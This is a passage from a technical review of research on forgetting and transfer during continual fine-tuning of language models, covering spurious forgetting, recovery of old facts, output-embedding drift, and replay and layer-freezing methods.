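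| Stage | Training data | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Biographies of 100,000 people | The facts |
| Old task | Questions and answers about people from that group | How to answer questions from facts it already has |
| New task | Questions and answers about 20,000 new people | New facts, with the same kinds of question |

After training on the old task, the model answered nearly all the old questions correctly. In the first 150 steps of training on the new task, its accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10%, and it later rose only to about 20%. Those 150 steps covered 7,200 questions, or 6% of one pass through the new data.

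To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at different points, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data contained none of the answers in the test. Even so, the copies scored close to 100% during the first 150 steps of the new task and 96% at the end of it. (The collapse figures count only the first token of each answer. By the stricter measure used for the recovery, which requires the whole answer to be right, the model scored 11% after the new task.)

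Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, meaning that performance falls even though the knowledge is still stored. At lower learning rates the collapse came later, after as many as 1,000 steps, so it wasn't just an effect of starting training. It depended on the amount of new material, and the models forgot little when each task added only 20 or 200 new people.

The model in the main experiment learned its facts in pre-training, so the experiment did not show what happens to knowledge gained during a task stream. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on facts about five successive groups of 20,000 new people, using only questions and answers. They report that spurious forgetting persisted.

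### What task alignment means here

Zheng and colleagues explain the collapse by dividing performance into two parts:

$$\text{task performance} = \text{task alignment} + \text{underlying knowledge}.$$

Task alignment is the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. Performance is only figuratively the sum of knowledge and alignment, since a model with all the knowledge and no alignment would score near zero, not half.

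The old and new tasks ask the same six kinds of question, and the model reached 99.9% on the new ones, so it apparently hasn't forgotten how to answer questions, although the term suggests it has. When asked for the birthday of someone from the old group, it presumably still answers with a date, but the wrong one. It has followed the instruction and still stores the fact, but it can't retrieve the fact from the person's name.

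Zheng and colleagues compared how different stages of training changed the model's weights. For each weight matrix, they found the main directions in which each stage had changed it, then measured the angle between the directions of two stages. An angle near zero means both stages changed the matrix in the same directions, and an angle near 90 degrees means the directions were unrelated. During the first 150 steps on the new task, the weights changed in nearly the same directions as they had during the old task. In later steps they changed in different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which are closest to the input.

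They infer from this that the first steps undo the old alignment and the later steps build a different one. The angles alone can't show that the first steps undo the old alignment, because they would be just as small if the new task had continued the old changes. The loss is better evidence, since it rose sharply on old questions during the first steps while it fell on new ones.

However, blocking the supposed reversal did little to prevent forgetting. Zheng and colleagues recorded the average direction of the first 150 steps over ten trials, then trained again while preventing updates along it. The best version ended with 13% accuracy on the old task, barely above ordinary training. The directions from the ten trials had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4 (identical directions would give 1), so there may be many ways to undo the alignment, and blocking one would not prevent the others.

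### Freezing the bottom layers

A change in a bottom layer passes through every layer above it. Zheng and colleagues analyze this in a simplified network of $L$ linear layers, each of which adds its result to its input. If no weight matrix is larger than $\delta$ and no update is larger than $\varepsilon$, the change in the final output is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\lVert X^0\rVert,$$

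where $\lVert X^0\rVert$ is the size of the input. Keeping some layers fixed reduces the number that contribute. But this bound limits only the size of the change and doesn't reveal whether the old answers survive it. It also doesn't favor the bottom layers over the top ones, a choice that rests on the measured angles.

In the experiment, freezing the bottom layers preserved more of the old task than any other method that stored no old data:

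| Method | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Blocking the early direction | 13.3 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| LAMOL | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting early weight changes afterwards | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing eight layers | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Freezing seven layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

The recovery test suggests that the sequentially trained model retained about 96% of the old answers, so more than half of them were still inaccessible with freezing, but far fewer were with replay.

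Zheng and colleagues then trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on the TRACE stream. As in the original study, scores on some tasks dropped sharply, occasionally to zero, and rebounded during later training. Freezing the bottom three layers throughout raised the final average from 47.4 to 53.2, and freezing six raised it to 51.9. Some of this gain may come from better learning rather than less forgetting.

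The right number of frozen layers also varies. In another experiment, the same model had to learn ten successive batches of edited facts. Freezing three layers lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%, while freezing one layer after the first batch raised it to 70.9%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a chat model already knows how to do tasks like those in TRACE, so it needs fewer adjustable layers for them than for unfamiliar facts and formats. A developer who doesn't know the next task can't easily choose how many layers to freeze.

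They also report that brief fine-tuning removed a chat model's safety refusals, and that equally brief training on a few refusals restored nearly all of them.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Zheng and colleagues needed old questions to bring the facts back. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which a model regains access to old facts while training only on new ones.

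The researchers randomly divided the possible answers to each question into two halves, so that Boston might be in one and Denver in the other. In pre-training, the model learned about two groups of 2,000 invented people, group A with answers from the first half and group B with answers from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people.

When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When they came only from the second half, recall of group B's facts was mostly unaffected, but recall of group A's facts went through three phases, which Palit and colleagues call collapse, recovery and erosion. In a standard transformer, recall of group A's facts fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and then gradually declined to 75%.

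The collapse was deeper in a simpler transformer that had attention layers but not the usual feedforward layers between them. At its lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of group A's facts. But for 86% of group A's facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. Boston still ranked above the other cities in the first half, but some city in the second half now ranked above Boston.

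Recovery depended on how many of the new facts the model had learned rather than on the number of steps. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the low point came between steps 34 and 100, but the model always knew 36% to 44% of the new facts by then. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. Some of the damage from a high learning rate may therefore be temporary, although a developer who stops training at the low point will still have a damaged model.

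### A small model of memory

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a two-layer network that stores facts as pairs of keys and values. The key stands for the question and the value for the answer. The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where every fact shares the vector $\mu$ and only fact $i$ has the random vector $e_i$. In a question about someone's hometown, $\mu$ corresponds to the wording common to all such questions and $e_i$ to the name. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common.

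The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1k_i$. A normalization step then rescales every hidden state to the same length, and the second layer uses the result to assign a probability to each possible answer.

When the network learns a new fact $b$, the update to $W_1$ also moves the hidden state of an old fact $a$, by an amount that depends on how much their keys overlap. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $e_a$ and $e_b$ contribute little, and the overlap between any two keys is close to $\alpha$. With $n_B$ new facts, the old hidden state therefore moves at the rate

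$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B.$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the error signal from new fact $b$ (the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state), and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average of these signals. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact $a$, so all the old hidden states move together in the direction that reduces the average error on the new facts. The hidden states move faster when the keys have more in common.

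If the new answers all come from the second half, the errors on the new facts all push the model toward second-half answers. This common shift makes those answers more likely for every question, including questions about group A. The relative positions of the old hidden states barely change, so Boston still ranks above the other first-half cities. If the new answers come from both halves, most of the shared error cancels out, leaving only gradual forgetting.

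Normalization first deepens the collapse and then reverses it. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the length of the part of a hidden state that is specific to one fact. Rescaling multiplies the specific part by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. If $\sigma=1$ and the shift grows from 0 to 3, the specific part shrinks to about a third of its original size. Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the shift:

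$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how far the shared direction favors the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the fact-specific parts. At first, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive because a push towards the second half helps, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative because the specific parts still point to wrong answers, and both terms make the shift grow.

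Once the network predicts answers in the correct half, the shared direction can't help it choose among them, and $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ falls to about zero. As the network learns the individual facts, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. A large shift now obscures information that the new facts need, so training reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization step, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

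Erosion comes from the small chance overlaps that the approximation leaves out. These overlaps move each old fact in its own direction, and no term in the equations moves it back. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of the 128 old facts in group A, the others' lowest accuracy rose from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy rose only from 54% to 62%. In this network, replaying a few old facts mainly kept the others accessible and did little to stop the slower erosion.

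### Removing one direction from each update

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation on OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pre-trained language model. They tracked 422 real facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning, and trained it on new facts whose answers began with different tokens. One run used facts about invented people with random attributes, and the other used facts about real products and their manufacturers.

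In the small network, the shared part of the update changes the weights along a single direction. The researchers therefore took the total change in each weight matrix of OLMo's layers, $\Delta W$, and found its largest component, $\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts ordered by size. They subtracted this component from the trained weights and tested the model again without further training. The table gives recall in percent:

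| New facts | Step | Old facts, trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Subtracting a random component of the same size changed nothing. The real edit also removed some of the new learning, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training. To check this in the product run, the researchers compared edited and ordinary models that knew the same share of the new facts. When both knew 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. When both knew 66%, they recalled 79% and 72%. The edit therefore did more than undo recent training, though its advantage was fairly small by the later stage.

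Without the edit, old facts began to return only in the run with invented people. Palit and colleagues suggest that product names kept the shift useful, since the name of a car model helps to predict that the manufacturer is a carmaker. This explanation is tentative because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pre-trained model. If it is right, spontaneous recovery should be uncommon in instruction tuning, where the input normally helps to predict the answer.

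### Tokens missing from the new data

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, place much of the damage in the last matrix of the network, which Palit and colleagues' edit left alone. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. The model scores token $t$ by multiplying its row $w_t$ by the final hidden state $h$, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for row $t$ is

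$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h,$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and the bracketed term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A token that never occurs as a correct answer in the new data gets a push in only one direction, which makes it less likely. Each push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny.

Adam, the usual training algorithm, can turn even small pushes like these into sizeable weight changes. It divides the recent average gradient by a measure of the gradient's typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$, normally $10^{-8}$. If a weight's gradient is always $10^{-7}$, Adam still moves the weight by about 91% of the learning rate, almost as far as if the gradient were a thousand times larger. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, the step would be about 0.1% of the learning rate.

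Han and colleagues tested this mainly by training English-centred models on Korean text and measuring how much their loss rose on other domains, such as English and code. In five models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without reducing what the models learned. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed 0.4% to 12%. Raising $\epsilon$ for the output matrix alone removed 39% to 68% across seven models with up to 12 billion parameters.

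How much raising $\epsilon$ helps depends on the new data. Han and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on Alpaca's English instructions and on a Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca. Raising $\epsilon$ removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting with the Korean instructions but only 6% to 15% with the English ones. With the English instructions, freezing feedforward layers reduced forgetting more than raising $\epsilon$ did, but it usually reduced learning too. Output embeddings therefore seem to explain only a small part of the forgetting caused by varied instructions in a familiar language.

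A narrow classification stage could be different. If the loss covers only the response, a stage on stance classification has three permitted answers, so almost all of the vocabulary is absent from the targets. By Han and colleagues' reasoning, this should make the words needed for all other tasks less probable. But one-word answers also give the model far fewer predictions to learn from than 40 million tokens of Korean text, and their experiments don't include a task this narrow.

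Editing the output matrix after training to subtract the drift shared by the absent tokens reversed less than 5% of the forgetting in three models, including OLMo 2 1B. Han and colleagues found that other changes in the same matrix had compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone left those changes with nothing to offset. This doesn't contradict Palit and colleagues' successful edit, which changed different matrices after training on different data. It does suggest a gap in their small memory model, in which the output weights for old answers hardly move. They trained that model with plain gradient descent, which makes only tiny updates when gradients are tiny.

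Where the damage occurs in the model also affects which defence against forgetting works. When Han and colleagues froze the bottom layers of a small Qwen model while training it on Korean text, the model forgot more and learned less than with ordinary training.

### Features that merge

*Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, by Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), describes damage that would be harder to reverse. It starts from the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents many more features (such as a topic, a language or a tone) than its hidden state has dimensions. Each feature has a direction $f_i$ and a strength $a_i$, and the hidden state is their sum. Reading off feature $i$ then gives

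$$f_i^\top h = a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,(f_i^\top f_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. Two given features are rarely active together in varied pre-training data, so small overlaps between them cause little interference. In a narrow task, some features may occur together in almost every example. Chen and colleagues argue that a model short of space will then merge these features into one direction, because fitting the training data never requires separating them.

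Suppose every text about public health in a fine-tuning set calls for a one-word label. If the feature for public health merges with the one for short answers, a later request for an article on vaccination will activate both. If the two features, $f_a$ and $f_b$, were perpendicular and equally strong before merging, an input that should activate only $f_a$ now produces $(f_a+f_b)/2$, so half the signal goes to the wrong feature. If the error is large enough that another token scores higher than the correct one, the model writes the wrong word.

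This account could explain how narrow training changes the form of answers to unrelated requests. But the derivation assumes idealized weights in which each row controls exactly one feature, while in real networks each row affects several. The theory also implies that some distinctions are truly lost. In the biography experiments, the model went on to answer 96% of the old questions, which it could hardly have done if it had merged the features identifying different people, so merging can't have been the main cause of that collapse.

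Chen and colleagues used the theory to design an additional loss, AEGIS, which limits changes in the correct token's lead over every competing token on a sample of general tasks. Across 14 fine-tuning tasks and three model families, it outperformed representative existing methods on both the new tasks and general abilities, using about 1.3 times the usual compute. As with the function-vector methods, this success only weakly supports the theory. A more direct test would measure whether feature directions move closer together during fine-tuning, and whether the abilities that rely on those features decline most.

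### From facts to instructions

The biography experiments test recall of facts about invented people, where the questions hardly vary and an answer can be wrong in only a few ways. None of them uses instructions that combine a task, a format and several constraints in wording the model has never seen, so we can't tell from them whether a model would still write in lowercase or keep to a word limit when told to.

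The common shift is the part most likely to carry over to continual instruction tuning. A classification stage meets its two conditions, inputs with shared structure and answers from a small region of the vocabulary, better than most factual data does. A shift towards "favor", "against" and "none" would make those words more likely after every prompt that resembles the training prompts, and would hide other abilities without erasing them. This fits the rebounds on TRACE and the finding that instruction vectors can restore lost scores. Researchers could test this explanation by fine-tuning a chat model on stance classification, removing the largest component of each weight update, and running IFEval before and after the removal.

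### Retention or fast relearning?

When a model quickly recovers an ability, it may have kept the ability or relearned it quickly. The biography experiments rule out relearning for facts. Zheng and colleagues' retraining data contained no answers about the people in the test, and a model can't learn Curtis Emley's birthday from other people's birthdays. Palit and colleagues provide even stronger evidence, since their edit uses only the model's weights before and after training.

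Recovery after retraining is much weaker evidence that a skill survived than that facts did. Zheng and colleagues' test shows that the facts survived, but its recovery step used at least 150,000 old questions, and the same kind of training had taught the model to answer questions in the first place. Even if the new task had completely erased the old way of retrieving facts, the retraining would have taught it again.

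Instruction-following is a skill, so the same problem applies. Researchers can withhold a particular birthday from the retraining data, but any set of instructions and good answers also teaches a model to follow instructions. Psychologists deal with this by measuring savings, which is how much faster someone relearns material than they first learned it. The equivalent control would be to give the same recovery examples to a pre-trained model that had never been instruction-tuned. That model might also improve quickly. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* found that training on even one narrow task can bring out the ability to follow instructions.

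## Experiments on transfer between tasks

A model that retains what it learned from earlier tasks doesn't necessarily learn the next one any better. Most experiments so far, including those by Yin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, tested ways to limit forgetting and measured transfer as a secondary result. A few recent studies focus on finding or producing transfer. On instruction-formatted tasks, the gains are usually a few points and appear mainly when the new task has little data, and unrelated tasks sometimes contribute nearly as much as related ones.

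### Why ample data hides transfer

Meng and colleagues argue that an earlier task can help a new one only if the new task leaves room for improvement, the help continues throughout training, and the earlier task is suitable.

An invented learning curve illustrates the first condition. Suppose that after training on $N$ of its own examples, a model scores $90 - 200/\sqrt{N}$ on a task, and that what it learned earlier is worth 50 extra examples:

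| Own examples | Score without head start | Score with head start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 8.3 |
| 5,000 | 87.17 | 87.19 | 0.01 |

The model starts both tasks with the same knowledge, but no ordinary test could detect a gain of a hundredth of a point. The original TRACE stream, with 5,000 examples per task, is therefore poorly suited to detecting forward transfer.

Real tasks behave similarly. On one of the TRACE arithmetic tasks, a model with half a billion parameters scored 39.7% after training on ten examples and 58.8% after 500. With ten examples, data from an earlier task improved the score by 6.6 points, but this gain shrank as the number of new-task examples grew. On some other tasks, the earlier data eventually hurt performance because it took up training time that could have gone to the new task.

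Larger models need fewer examples, so they have less to gain from earlier tasks. On TRACE, even the best choice of earlier task did not improve Qwen2.5-7B's performance. On NumGLUE, a set of eight arithmetic tasks in different formats, the largest possible gain was 3.3 points for the half-billion-parameter model but only 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Measuring headroom with extra examples of the same task can miss some transfer, because other data can contain something those examples lack. For instance, an earlier task that taught the model to show its working might help with arithmetic, no matter how many bare answers the arithmetic task supplied. Written reasoning helped with arithmetic in the original TRACE experiments.

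### Old weights or old data

To test the second condition, Meng and colleagues compared ways of transferring knowledge from an earlier task to a new one. Training on each new task alone gave an average accuracy of 44.7%. Starting from weights trained on the earlier task helped at first, but the advantage disappeared with further training. Adding a penalty that pulled the weights towards that starting point throughout training raised the average to 45.3%, and mixing the earlier task's data into every batch raised it to 45.5%.

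These differences are too small to establish a firm ranking. But if the result for starting weights holds more widely, it is a problem for sequential fine-tuning, which transfers knowledge from earlier tasks only through those weights.

The method that Meng and colleagues built on these findings replays the data most likely to help the new task. Before training on task $t$, it measures the average gradient $g_t$ over ten batches, always from the same untrained LoRA matrices. It then compares this gradient with the stored gradient of each earlier task $j$:

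$$\text{score}(j,t)=\frac{g_j\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_j\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}.$$

A high score means both tasks require similar changes to the weights. Half the training batches then come from earlier tasks, with more from higher-scoring tasks. An extra loss term keeps the model's predictions close to those of saved copies from earlier stages.

Each task had 50 examples, and the store had room for 100 per finished task, enough to hold everything the model had trained on. The first number in each cell is the average accuracy right after each task's own stage, and the second is the average at the end of the stream:

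| Stream and model | Sequential fine-tuning | Uniform replay | Selected replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, 0.5B | 39.8, 26.4 | 42.7, 45.1 | 43.9, 47.5 |
| TRACE, 7B | 66.0, 58.4 | 66.2, 65.6 | 67.0, 68.4 |
| NumGLUE, 0.5B | 31.6, 28.4 | 31.4, 33.6 | 33.0, 35.3 |
| NumGLUE, 7B | 58.7, 55.5 | 57.9, 57.8 | 58.2, 58.8 |

Selected replay had the best final average in every row. Forward transfer should show up in the first number of each pair, where selected replay beat uniform replay by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, with standard deviations between runs of 1.1 to 2.4 points. Selected replay also uses the extra loss term, which uniform replay lacks. On TRACE with the small model, a self-distillation method that stored no old data reached 42.7% right after training, the same as uniform replay, which means much of the improvement over sequential fine-tuning doesn't require old examples.

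The table has no models trained on one task alone. The 44.7% from the earlier comparison is a rough substitute if, as it seems, it covers the same five classification tasks with 50 examples each. By that standard, even the best method trained on the task stream (43.9%) learned new tasks no better than a fresh model would have.

### Against a model trained on one task

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* includes the missing comparison, a separate LoRA module trained for each task. The researchers also trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with LoRA on six instruction-formatted tasks with 2,000 training examples each: detecting anger in tweets, naming emotions, sorting news by topic, logical inference, writing one-sentence summaries and writing headlines.

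Right after each stage, the sequentially trained model scored on average 1.8 points higher than the separate modules. Later training lowered its scores on earlier tasks by an average of 2.1 points. The final averages were 55.21 for the sequential model and 55.20 for the separate modules, so forgetting almost exactly cancelled the gain from earlier tasks. With a different task order, the early advantage was only 0.4 points, and the sequential model finished 2 points below the separate modules. Each task's test had only 200 questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

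Training on earlier tasks can hurt a model's performance on a later task before it trains on that task, but help afterward. In one run, which combined replay with one of the paper's own techniques, the model scored 1.5 points lower than the starting model on tasks it hadn't yet trained on. After training on those tasks, it scored 1.5 points higher than the separate modules. Answer format might explain the early loss. The classification instructions asked for a number, such as 1 for an angry tweet, and a model that has just learned to answer with numbers may write poor summaries until it trains on summaries.

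### What isolation rules out

Separate modules, like Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate networks, have zero backward transfer because later training can't change the answers to an old task. The answers therefore can't get worse or better, a trade-off that Chen and colleagues also describe in their survey.

An average backward transfer of zero may mean that the tasks never affected one another, or that gains on some tasks cancelled out losses on others. Scores for individual tasks can distinguish the two cases.

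Methods that train a separate module for each task can still transfer knowledge from earlier tasks to later ones, since a new module can start from older ones or use their output. Other methods isolate only part of what the model learns. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* gives each task its own LoRA module and adds a shared one for knowledge that several tasks can use. The shared module allows transfer in both directions between earlier and later tasks, but it also brings back the risk of forgetting.

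### Updating old prompts with new data

Tiwari and Ji (2026), in *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, tried to get backward transfer from prompt tuning, which normally isolates tasks. The model stays frozen, and each task gets a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input. Unlike an instruction, a soft prompt doesn't consist of words. Continual methods usually freeze each soft prompt after training on its task.

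Tiwari and Ji first let new tasks update old prompts freely. When they trained on reading questions with several possible answers, accuracy on an unrelated word-meaning task fell by 16 points. Related tasks suffered too, although the paper gives conflicting figures for some pairs. These are the changes in accuracy on the earlier task, in points:

| Earlier task, later task | Free update, first comparison | Free update, second comparison | Constrained update |
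|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews, Amazon reviews | −4.4 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Yelp reviews, Amazon reviews | −12.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Yes/no questions, reading questions | −4.0 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

For the two pairs of review tasks, the comparisons give conflicting results even on whether the free update did harm, so the claim that it hurts related tasks is less certain than the first set of results suggests.

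Their method, SABER, decides which old prompts to update and limits how they can change. During each task's own stage, it finds the three main directions in which that task's gradients pointed and stores them as the columns of a matrix $U_i$. When a new task arrives, it computes the new task's gradient $g$ for the old prompt and measures how much of $g$ lies along the stored directions:

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert U_iU_i^\top g\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\right].$$

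SABER updates the old prompt only if this share is at least 0.1 and the average gradients of the two tasks point in broadly the same direction. It then removes the part of the gradient that lies along the stored directions:

$$\Delta u_i=(I-U_iU_i^\top)\,g.$$

Suppose a prompt had only two adjustable numbers and the old task depended mainly on the first. A new gradient of (3, 4) would have a share of 3/5, or 0.6, so the prompt would qualify if the directions also agreed. The update would use (0, 4) and leave the first number unchanged. After each update, SABER adds the update's direction to the protected ones. A second version chooses prompts by checking whether the old prompt makes the losses on the two tasks more similar.

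It is clearer why the method protects old tasks than why it should improve them. Tiwari and Ji prove that sufficiently small constrained steps can't raise the loss on the new task, but the proof doesn't cover the old task's loss. The method also selects for overlap between the gradients, which the update then removes. Any improvement on the old task has to come from directions outside the three protected ones.

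SABER's backward transfer was positive on two streams of 15 tasks, each run in two orders. It ranged from +0.9 to +3.1 points with T5-Large and from +0.1 to +2.8 with LLaMA-2-7B. All the methods it was compared with had negative backward transfer, though often only slightly. On the T5-Large classification stream, SABER's average fell from +1.95 to −1.78 when it updated old prompts without selecting them, and to −0.75 when it selected them but did not constrain the updates. Selecting prompts and constraining updates therefore both seem necessary.

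These gains require 34% to 44% more training time, and the system must still match each request to its soft prompt. The gains are also mainly in backward transfer. With T5-Large, the version with generally larger backward gains had slightly negative forward transfer, between −0.3 and −1.2.

### Does task similarity predict transfer?

Tiwari and Ji report that, across eight pairs of tasks, backward transfer was generally better when the gradient share was higher. Transfer ranged from +1.92 points for a pair of review datasets with a share of 0.44 to −0.47 points for a pair with a share of 0.05. But they chose these pairs as representative examples, and the +1.92 is hard to reconcile with the +0.1 in the table above, which seems to be for the same two review datasets.

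In a fuller test, Meng and colleagues trained on every ordered pair of TRACE tasks and checked which measure of similarity best identified the most helpful source task. Similarity in gradient direction identified it for four of the eight tasks, all of them among the five classification tasks. Similarity between the input texts identified it for one task, about as many as random choice would.

In Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, topic was an unreliable guide too. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. Here are some of the accuracies:

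| Training data | School maths | Flipkart product reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 13.4 | 57.9 | 53.0 |
| Computer code | 19.2 | 70.9 | 51.2 |
| Toxicity labels | 12.7 | 83.9 | 51.0 |
| Amazon product reviews | 13.0 | 40.0 | 69.1 |
| Flipkart product reviews | 14.6 | 92.7 | 77.2 |

Training on code improved school maths scores more than training on arithmetic did. Krishna and colleagues link this to answer length, since solutions to school maths problems are closer in length to the code answers than to the short arithmetic ones. Training on toxicity labels raised the Flipkart score by 20 points, while training on Amazon reviews lowered it by almost 24. The share of each label in the training data also affected transfer. When the researchers raised the proportion of negative Flipkart reviews from about 20% to 50%,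 the IMDb score of the model trained on them dropped from 77.2 to 57.8.

The starting model had no instruction tuning, so these scores probably exaggerate how much knowledge transferred between tasks. A base model has to learn to give a recognizable answer, and almost any set of questions with short answers can teach that.

Knowledge sometimes transfers better between similar tasks. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to predict one numerical property of materials roughly halved its error on another, from 16 to 7.9. Training on symbolic tasks, such as classifying crystals, rarely helped with numerical predictions. *A Framework for Quantifying How Pre-Training and Context Benefit In-Context Learning* (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on a similar task gave 3% higher accuracy than fine-tuning on a dissimilar one. In one experiment in *The Inherent Limits of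 Pretrained LLMs* (2025), a model tuned only on text generation scored 35% on an unfamiliar inference task, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Tuning on related kinds of task raised the score to 53%.

Tasks that use the same parts of a network can also interfere with each other. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that mattered for pairs of very different tasks. The more components two tasks shared, the more training on one harmed performance on the other. Freezing the shared components recovered some of the lost performance, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

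This is compatible with the success of gradient direction as a predictor, because two tasks may rely on the same weights but need to change them in opposite ways. When Meng and colleagues kept the size of each gradient and discarded its direction, their measure picked the best source for only one task in eight.

### Knowledge, instructions or format?

Training on earlier tasks can improve performance on a later one without transferring task knowledge. On six pairs of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, Meng and colleagues found that data from another task usually lowered the loss, but unrelated tasks helped almost as much as related ones. On TRACE, the best source for simplifying German news was arithmetic problems, which reduced the loss by 0.85, compared with 0.45 for summaries of council meetings.

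The arithmetic problems can't have taught the model much German, but they may have kept it from memorizing its 50 German examples. In 500 steps of four examples each, a model trained only on the German task would see each example 40 times, while one trained on a half-and-half mixture would see it about 20 times. Training on the German task alone for 250 steps would test this explanation.

Continual pre-training avoids the ambiguity about instructions because it doesn't use any. Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, trained models on successive domains of plain text and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average prediction loss. One model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on prose, Python and mathematics. Its perplexity on JavaScript fell from 23.05 after the prose stage to 16.87 at the end of training, although JavaScript was not one of the training domains. Its perplexity on biomedical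 and Chinese text hardly changed.

The drop in perplexity probably comes from syntax that Python and JavaScript share. It can't come from reading instructions better or giving shorter answers, and the two unrelated domains serve as a control. But Ganguli doesn't disclose the architecture and reports forward-transfer results only for models that use it, so a model with an ordinary architecture might have gained as much. Lower perplexity also doesn't show that the model could write a JavaScript program to a user's specification.

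For instruction tuning, the most useful control is an earlier task with the same answer format but unrelated content. Suppose a model scores 60% on a monetary policy task after training on that task alone, 64% if it first learns to label film reviews with one word, and 68% if it first learns to label financial news with one word. About 4 points of the 8-point gain would come from the format or from general practice, and about 4 from something specific to finance. Financial news with shuffled labels would be a second control because it keeps the topic and format but removes the link between a text and its correct label.

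Testing after training on the new task also reduces any advantage from already knowing the format, because a model trained on that task alone has by then learned the format too. With only ten examples, it may not have learned it fully, so some of the advantage could remain. To test whether a gain comes from better reading of instructions, researchers could repeat the comparison with the instruction replaced by a code that only identifies the task. A gain that depended on understanding the instruction should then disappear, while knowledge of the topic should still help.

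The strictest test would use invented facts. One model could first learn the birth cities of a group of invented people, and a second model those of a different group. Both would then learn to name a person's country of birth. The test would cover people from the first model's group who didn't appear in the country training. Both models would have practised the same instructions and formats, but only the first would have learned the facts needed to answer.

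## Experiments that change the training method

If a model forgets less when it learns the same task by a different method, the training method must be part of the cause of forgetting. Since 2025, several groups have compared training methods in this way, mostly supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Models trained on their own answers usually forgot much less than models trained on answers from another source. It's less clear that this protects instruction-following, because most of the studies report IFEval only as part of an average. In the study with the most separate IFEval scores, a method that trains on the model's own answers did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

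### Given answers and a model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning makes every answer in the training data more probable, including answers the model had given a very low probability. In the earlier example, the reference headline was "protesters target french research ship". A model that writes "protesters held after bid to stop antarctic vessel" has followed the instruction just as well, but the loss depends only on the reference wording. Training therefore shifts the model towards the reference writers' style, even if its own style was fine.

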